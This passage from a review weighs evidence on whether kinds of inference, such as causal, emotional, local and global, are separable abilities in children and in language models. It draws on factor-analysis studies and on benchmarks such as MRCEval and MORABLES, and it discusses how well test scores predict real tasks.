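The first change replaced raw scores with the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, after the usual correction for guessing. This stretches out differences near the top and bottom of the scale, where raw scores bunch together. The second change let model size influence the factors directly. With both changes, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variation. The first factor was strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects, the second on sarcasm, humour and causal judgement, and the third on tasks with many steps.

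The number of abilities that factor analysis finds can depend on how researchers scale the scores. Kearns concludes that the general factor in earlier studies was only a stand-in for model size, but the thesis's own results suggest that rescaling the scores broke up that factor. When Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out, the three factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as when size was included. All three factors also still correlated with size.

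Causal judgement and sarcasm shared a factor, which is weak evidence that understanding why something happened and understanding what a speaker means are related in models. But each ability had only one task, made of short multiple-choice items, and none of the 19 tasks tests comprehension of a whole story.

### What reading research found in people

Psychologists have looked for separate inference skills in human readers much more directly, and have had trouble finding them. In *The dimensionality of inference making*, the Language and Reading Research Consortium and Muijselaar (2017) tested children aged 4 to 9, with 386 to 690 in each grade. The children listened to two stories and answered eight questions about each, four requiring local inferences and four global ones. The researchers compared three explanations of the answers: one general inference ability, that ability plus an effect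 of each story, and the general ability and story effects plus separate factors for local and global inference.

The most complex explanation fitted best in every grade, but the separate factors contributed little. Reliability here means how consistently the questions measure a factor, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Factor | Variation explained | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Inference in general | 19–28% | 0.78–0.85 |
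| The particular story | 3–14% | 0.01–0.75 |
| Local or global inference | 2–6% | 0.00–0.34 |

On average, the story a question belonged to mattered more than the kind of inference it required. On a separate listening test, scores on literal questions correlated with scores on inferential questions about as strongly as scores on local questions did with scores on global ones.

Muijselaar and the consortium suggest that both kinds of inference contribute to the same situation model, so a child who misses one inference may also miss the next. Each kind also contains several of the constructionists' classes. A local inference can be about a pronoun or a cause, for example, so the local questions may not have much in common. With only eight questions of each kind per grade, the test was unlikely to detect a small difference. The researchers also think types of inference might separate more clearly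 in older children.

Larger tests have given similar results. Muijselaar, Swart and colleagues (2017), in *The Dimensions of Reading Comprehension in Dutch Children*, gave 77 questions to 996 fourth-graders. Once they had allowed for general reading comprehension, question type explained hardly any further differences between children. An earlier study by Basaraba and colleagues did find a distinction between literal, inferential and evaluative questions, but it used only 20 questions about one text.

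Other evidence suggests that the types are not simply interchangeable. According to studies that Muijselaar reviews, vocabulary predicts children's global inferences better than their local ones, and poor comprehenders have more trouble with global inferences. The Texas LD Center summarizes research on students from middle school to college in which inference links word reading, vocabulary and background knowledge to comprehension. Inference as a whole therefore seems useful for explaining reading, even though its subtypes are hard to measure separately.

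Factor analysis only shows which skills vary together across readers. Two skills could involve different mental steps and still rise together because children learn both by reading a lot. So the thirteen classes could describe what texts leave out well without corresponding closely to separate abilities.

### Are inference types separate abilities in models?

No published study seems to have tested directly whether different types of inference question require different abilities. Most of the tests described so far report average scores for each type, which show only which types are harder. BART, for example, did better on feelings than on causes in FairytaleQA. If every model scored lower on causes by about the same amount, one general ability could explain both scores. If the two types required separate abilities, models would rank differently on causes than on feelings.

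The contrast between large and small models in MRCEval suggests that following a passage that contradicts what a model already knows is partly a separate skill. Gemma 3 27B ranked very differently at listing characters' beliefs and at answering questions about the same stories, which could be an effect of the tasks' different formats.

The closest thing to a suitable dataset for factor analysis is MRCEval, which has scores for 28 models on thirteen skills. But a factor that seems to reflect a skill could instead reflect the dataset its questions came from. The number of models is also small, since *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats more than 100 as a requirement. Adding many versions of the same model wouldn't help much, because they tend to make similar mistakes. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by treating each family of models as a unit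 when they estimated uncertainty.

A proper test would give models from many families causal, emotional, referential and thematic questions about the same stories, in both formats. People should take it too, because their abilities may be organized differently from models'. *CogBattery* reports that working-memory scores correlated at 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in models, and the models' scores were too consistent for measurement error to explain the difference.

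### Prediction without a clear construct

Someone choosing a model to summarize customer complaints may not care whether causal and emotional inference are separate abilities. If models that score higher on an inference test also write better summaries, the test is useful, whatever it measures. Psychologists call this predictive validity. For example, the children's inference test could not separate local from global inference, but its total score correlated at 0.56 to 0.76 with the children's general listening comprehension.

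Scores on some benchmarks can also predict scores on others. Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and predicted how the top fifth of models would do on it. The average squared error on the rescaled scores was 3.56 using only model size, 1.47 using an existing method based on scores on the other tasks, and 1.16 using Kearns's own method. The difference between the last two methods could be due to chance, and about 70% of it came from one task.

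All of these predictions were from multiple-choice tasks to other multiple-choice tasks in the same collection. That is the easiest case if format matters as much as Desai and colleagues found. Predicting how well a model will summarize complaints involves both a new format and new texts.

A test score can also stop predicting performance when conditions change. If a developer trains a model on a test's items, the model's score can rise without any improvement in its summaries. Users who know why a test predicts well can guess when it will stop. For example, if a Story Cloze score depends on the style of the endings, it won't carry over to stories whose endings all come from one careful writer.

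Kane treats a prediction as an interpretation that needs its own evidence. For inference tests, some of that evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Researchers could have the models with published MORABLES scores analyse unpublished stories, then ask the writers to rate the analyses, as Subbiah and colleagues did. If the models that choose the right moral more often also earned higher ratings, a MORABLES score would be a reasonable guide to which model to use for literary analysis, even if nobody could say exactly which ability it measures.
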